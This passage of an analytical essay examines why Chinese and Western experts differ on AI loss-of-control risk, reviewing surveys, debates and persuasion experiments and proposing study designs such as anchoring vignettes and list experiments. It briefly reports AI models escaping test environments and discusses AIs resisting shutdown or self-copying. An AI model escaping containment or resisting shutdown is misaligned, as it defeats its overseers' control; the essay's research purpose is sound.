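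The theory explains the tone of September 2026 well, but it can't show whether a warning is true. An American company may benefit from talk of extinction and also be right about it. Dong partly accepts this, writing that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Company interest is also a poor explanation for the warning from Geoffrey Hinton, whose speech in Shanghai opens the commentary, because he left Google in 2023 and has said much the same thing ever since.

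Dong thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer countries to try different rules and learn from one another. That could work for deepfakes or job losses, where a country mostly suffers from its own mistakes. It would not be enough for loss of control if one badly contained system could do damage everywhere, because every country's risk would then depend on whichever country had the weakest rules.

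### The same suspicion in the United States

Americans made nearly the same accusations against Amodei. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. Vice-President JD Vance called demands for stronger regulation a "Trojan horse". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

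These critics mostly wanted less regulation, but people who want more of it can distrust Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to an industry policing itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the company leading the race.

Chinese state media borrowed from this American debate. The Global Times investigation quoted David Sacks and explained regulatory capture using the work of the American economist George Stigler. People's Daily Online cited the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press on the executives' possible motives. The Chinese critics also objected that the plan targets China, the one objection that most American critics would not share. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch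 up.

### The climate precedent

China has overcome suspicion of a foreign warning before. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how Chinese leaders came to treat climate change as their own problem. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but resisted binding limits because its power stations could barely meet its factories' demand. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said rich countries should cut emissions first and developing ones had to prioritize growth. Some commentators outside the mainstream wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) by the West to hold China back.

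Chan places the turning point in the second half of the 2000s and attributes it to a domestic cause. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that climate change already threatened ecosystems and food supplies, partly by worsening droughts. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and public talk of a conspiracy stopped. Chan concludes that Beijing will take large AI risks more seriously if it sees them as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

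Chan's dates also show that a government can accept that a danger is real without agreeing to others' terms for dealing with it. Hu's speech came a year after the report. In 2009 China promised to reduce emissions per unit of economic output, which allowed total emissions to keep rising. If AI follows the same path, Beijing could fully accept that losing control of AI is a real risk and still refuse to slow down for years.

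It is less certain that belief drove the change. Chan argues that a country worried only about energy security would not be moving away from coal, which China has plenty of. But coal causes smog, and in 2013 the government restricted its use around Beijing and other large cities to clean the air. Clean technology also became a huge export industry. Chan also acknowledges that censors may have silenced the climate sceptics, in which case the end of conspiracy talk doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

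The analogy with AI fails in several places. Government scientists could measure droughts, but nobody can measure how close AI is to escaping control, a contrast Dong also draws. The climate warnings came largely from scientists on a panel China helped found, not from companies preparing to sell shares. China could reduce the climate danger and earn money by making solar panels and batteries, but slowing AI would give it nothing comparable to sell. There is also much less time. The 2011 plan came 23 years after the panel was founded, while Amodei is worried about the coming year.

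A serious accident in China might convince leaders faster than a four-year study. It could involve a Chinese model, since researchers found in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a British government test environment. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing manages the release of open models. Based on the pandemic, Schaefer also expects that the government would not share what had happened, so other countries might see the new policy without learning the reason for it.

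## What studies could separate the explanations, and what have the nearest ones found?

Nobody appears to have given people in China and the West the same argument about AI risk and compared how much it changed their views. In the nearest studies, AI experts who knew the ideas behind the extinction argument tended to worry more, which fits the explanation that ideas have spread unequally. But well-informed people who argued about AI risk for eight weeks hardly changed their minds, which fits real disagreement.

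### Experts who know the ideas worry more

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Most of the people Field invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and roughly one in ten replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

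One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in the argument that people could lose control of AI, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of the experts who knew this idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

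Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Unfamiliarity could also explain some of the difference between countries. If a smaller share of researchers in Beijing than in Berkeley know about instrumental convergence, researchers in Beijing might be less worried on average, even if those who know the argument judge it the same way in both places.

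But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Some of the link probably comes from the AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried.

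About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight, and about four of them (15%) trusted the off switch. If all ten or so safety researchers were among the 25 and none of them trusted it, which fits their average answer, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. By this rough calculation, the difference from the less familiar group would shrink from 26 points to 14.

Field also tested whether reading causes concern. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a real effect.

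### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

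The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's views. These were the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
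| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Some of even this small movement came from events outside the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

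Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

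Chinese and Western experts disagree about some of the same things, especially timing and whether a government could stop a rogue system, so the project makes it plausible that they would still disagree after a long and honest exchange. However, the organisers chose sceptics who had already discussed AI risk in an earlier forecasting tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded there. The project therefore shows that some informed people stay unconvinced, but not that most would.

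The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

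The sceptics said that demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds, and there have been some since. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, ten years earlier than superforecasters in the earlier tournament had expected. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out whether shared evidence brings informed people's views closer together.

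Neither study settles the Chinese case. Field reports answers by job, not by country, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opinions. Neither had to deal with censorship, or with readers who suspected the author of wanting to hold their country back.

### What one reading or talk can do

Larger experiments have found that brief exposure raises concern, at least among Americans and Britons. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, with 10,800 people in all. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but headlines contain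 hardly any argument.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

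A talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who heads the campaigning institute MIRI, had a clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares each person's answers before and after the talk for 89 audience members. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

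The study had no control group, the speaker was a co-author, and people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. The pattern is still useful for planning a comparison with China. If newcomers respond more than people who already know the arguments, and China has more newcomers, Chinese readers could seem easier to persuade than Western ones only because they are newer to the subject. Before the talk, though, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates, which doesn't fit Field's finding that familiarity goes with concern.

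The kind of harm a warning describes may matter too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public better than warnings about extinction. Most of the researchers work for communications and campaign groups, so they know the practical problem well but also have their own methods to promote.

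Existing experiments with Chinese participants were designed to answer other questions. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data from an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each person looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo describing an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and participants rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI.

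This design comes close to testing source discounting, and anyone can use the data to check whether Chinese readers believe a company less than a scientist. But it doesn't vary whether the company or scientist is Chinese or American. Also, 40 seconds with a post is enough time to take in a warning but not an argument.

### The same text under different names

A direct test would combine the best parts of these studies. Suppose a team recruits 1,200 AI researchers, half in China and half in the United States and Britain, from the author lists of the same conferences. At Field's response rate, that would take about 12,000 invitations. The team would then proceed as follows:

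1. Each researcher estimates the chance that people lose control of AI within 20 years, and explains in a few sentences why an AI might resist being switched off. Markers who don't know the researcher's country grade the explanation.
2. A computer assigns each researcher at random to one of four texts in their own language. One text is about an unrelated subject. The other three are the same argument for loss of control, with no author named, with Andrew Yao named, or with Geoffrey Hinton named.
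3. The researchers give a new estimate, take a short comprehension test and write down their strongest objection.
4. Three months later they give a final estimate.

The team could truthfully attribute the same passage to either Yao or Hinton by taking it from the paper on extreme AI risks they co-wrote in 2023. To measure distrust of company executives, the team could tell half the readers that Anthropic's chief executive also warns about loss of control.

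If the diffusion explanation is right, more of the Chinese researchers than the Western ones would fail to explain the argument at the start, and those who fail would then change their views as much as Westerners who fail. If the disagreement explanation is right, the Chinese researchers would pass the comprehension test, change their views less whoever the author was, and object to the argument itself. If readers discount an argument because of its source, Chinese readers would change their views for Yao but not for Hinton, or Western readers for Hinton but not for Yao.

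The grading in the first step matters because people judge their own knowledge poorly, and Field had only self-ratings. With the grades, the team can also compare newcomers with other newcomers.

Translation needs similar care. *The Information Framing Effect of "AI Unemployment"* (2024), a series of Chinese experiments, found that the format of figures on job losses changed how threatening AI seemed to people. If one version of a text gave the risk as "5%" and the other as "one in twenty", the team might mistake a difference in wording for a difference between countries. A second translator should therefore translate the Chinese text back into English without seeing the original.

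The main weakness is that one short text may have far less effect than years among worried colleagues. If Chinese readers didn't change their views, that would not prove they would still disagree after longer exposure. The sample is also small. With 150 people per text in each country and a yes-or-no question about concern, the margin of error on the difference between the two countries' responses would be about 16 percentage points. Asking for estimates before and after reading would reduce this, but the team would still detect only fairly large differences.

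A similar experiment with the general public could be much bigger. Kostka, of the Freie Universität Berlin, ran a survey experiment in mainland China through the American company Qualtrics, which recruited from eight online panels with at least 5.6 million members.

Researchers could also encourage people to read unfamiliar views over several months, as Chen and Yang did with students in Beijing. They tracked the students for 18 months, long enough to see beliefs change. Students who read foreign news became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, according to the American Economic Association's summary. To test whether reading also changes beliefs about AI risk, researchers could run a weekly quiz, with small prizes, on essays about AI, half of them sceptical.

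### Does "worried" mean the same thing in both countries?

Anchoring vignettes, in which every respondent rates short descriptions of invented people, correct for differences in how two countries use an answer scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced them. (Gary King also led the study of Chinese censorship in 2011.)

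Their best-known example compares China with Mexico. People in both countries rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The data cover 371 people in China and 551 in Mexico, according to the anchors documentation's *mexchn* page. Respondents in China reported having more say than those in Mexico, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not.

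The respondents also rated, on the same scale, how much say invented people had. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a post on a Harvard blog, explains that Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having a say. Once King and colleagues corrected for this, Mexico ranked higher. Vignettes have also corrected a comparison of eyesight in China and Slovakia, where an eye test could show which ranking was right.

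The method would work like this for AI. A survey asks people how worried they are about losing control of AI, from 1 to 5, and then asks how worried three invented people are:

- Anna has heard of the danger but never thinks about it.
- Ben puts the chance at one in twenty and sometimes lies awake over it.
- Clara has left her job to campaign for a pause.

Suppose a woman in Shanghai gives both herself and Ben a 2, while a man in Boston gives both himself and Ben a 4. Their raw answers are two points apart, yet both are as worried as Ben. The researcher compares people by where they stand relative to the invented characters. With three characters, there are seven possible positions, from less worried than Anna to more worried than Clara.

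If the gap between China and the West disappeared after this correction, there would be no difference in worry left to explain. If it remained, the researcher would still have to compare people who know the argument with people who don't. A gap only among those who don't know it would favour unequal spread, while a gap of the same size among those who do would favour disagreement.

The correction assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the characters, and that people in both countries understand the characters in the same way. Clara seems most likely to violate the second assumption, because leaving a job to campaign is riskier in China. Chinese respondents might decide that she must be desperate and rate her as more worried than Americans do. A better third character would show worry in a way that is about equally risky in both countries, perhaps by talking about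 it with friends every day.

### Counting hidden opinions

Unlike vignettes, a list experiment can correct for answers that people give out of caution, because respondents say only how many statements they agree with. In an invented example, a researcher gives 1,000 people in China a list of four harmless statements, and they agree with 2.10 of them on average. Another 1,000 people get the same four plus "AI may one day wipe out humanity", and they agree with 2.34. Because the lists are assigned at random, the extra 0.24 must come from the fifth statement, so about 24% of people agree with it. If only 17% say so when asked directly, about 7% are hiding their view.

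Keeping answers secret makes the estimate less precise, because people's answers to the four harmless statements vary a lot, which hides much of the effect. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is realistic, the 24% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 33%, so the researcher couldn't be sure that anyone was hiding anything. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 4,800 people per list.

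If many people in China hid their views and almost no one in the West did, that would be evidence of an expression gap. If people in both places answered the direct questions honestly, the researcher could then compare those who can explain the argument with those who can't, as with the vignettes.

The main problem is that the list may not hide a person's answer. Someone who agrees with all five statements would reveal their opinion by reporting five, so they may report four instead. Researchers usually guard against this by including statements that few people would accept together. The fifth statement can also change how people read the other four, especially if it is the only one about something frightening.

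### Following people and phrases

A good study of researchers who move between China and the West would interview them anonymously before they leave, several times during their first two years abroad, and again after they return. It would also collect their public statements.

The timing of any change would help tell the explanations apart. If the difference comes from unequal exposure to the ideas, anonymous estimates should change slowly, over months of reading and conversation. If it lies only in what people are willing to say publicly, public statements should change within weeks and anonymous estimates should stay the same. If the disagreement is real, neither should change much.

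Because people choose whether to move, a fairer comparison is between applicants who narrowly won a place at a Western university and those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups probably started with similar interests. Visa decisions can still undermine this comparison, because governments may refuse people from the fields or institutions that a study of AI needs.

Texts are easier to track than people. To measure a translation's effect, a researcher could count telltale phrases, such as the "treacherous turn" or the paperclip example, in Chinese articles about AI each month for two years before and after the Chinese version appears. Counts don't show agreement, so two readers who don't know each article's date should also mark whether it accepts the argument, rejects it or only mentions it. Duff's study of Chinese coverage included some of this marking but had no period before publication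 for comparison.

If the diffusion explanation is right, more articles should use the phrases after the translation, and many should accept the argument, whereas under the disagreement explanation the phrases should spread mainly in articles that reject it. If nothing changes, the translation may have reached nobody, or everyone interested may already have read the original. Scientists are quite likely to have read the original, since the 2021 paper by Liu, Gao, Huang and others cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in English six years after the Chinese edition came out. The design would therefore work better for newspapers and popular websites.

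Publishers also tend to translate a book when interest in its subject is rising, so mentions might have increased anyway. Comparing the book with a similar one that came out in Chinese a year or two later would help test this. If phrases from both books became more common at the same time, the cause would probably be rising interest in AI rather than either translation.

### When cases are not independent

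All comparisons between countries face Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies and argued that certain customs tended to go together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had copied their customs from one another. If ten neighbouring societies borrowed the same pair of customs from a single source, they are closer to one independent case than to ten.

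The same applies to surveys of AI risk. Suppose people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia all worry more than people in China. That looks like four findings, but the four countries share a language, websites and many of the same commentators. Statisticians can estimate how much independent information such a group contains. With *n* countries whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of cases is

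*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten countries with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide only as much information as 1.8 independent countries, so a researcher who treated them as ten independent countries would be far too confident about what causes concern.

Borrowing is also part of the diffusion explanation, so researchers should measure it rather than just remove it from the data. For example, they could record which foreign writers each country's newspapers quote. If countries whose newspapers quote the same writers have similar levels of concern, whatever their politics or traditions, that would favour diffusion. But newspapers may quote the writers their readers already agree with.

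That last difficulty is just as serious in studies of who knows whom. If a scientist in Shanghai starts writing papers with a worried colleague in Berkeley in 2024 and publishes a warning about loss of control in 2025, a map of co-authors would make this look like influence. But the scientist may have been worried already and sought out the colleague for that reason. If most people choose collaborators who share their interests, concern will cluster in the network even if nobody has persuaded anyone. Taking earlier publications into account helps only a little, because people may not have written about those interests before.

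Random selection can solve this, because it creates contacts that nobody chose. If a joint Chinese and Western summer school on AI had more good applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, then survey the winners and losers anonymously for several years. If the Chinese winners became more worried than the Chinese losers, contact with the arguments would be the cause. If the Chinese winners could explain the argument that AI could cause human extinction but were no more convinced by it than the losers, that would be good evidence of real disagreement, at least among people curious enough to apply.

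The organisers would also have to keep track of the losers' friends, because winners talk when they get home. Losers who learn the arguments from them would make the summer school look less effective than it was. This would have been a minor problem in the Beijing experiment, where Chen and Yang found that students passed on only a little of what they learned, but AI researchers who share a laboratory may well talk more.
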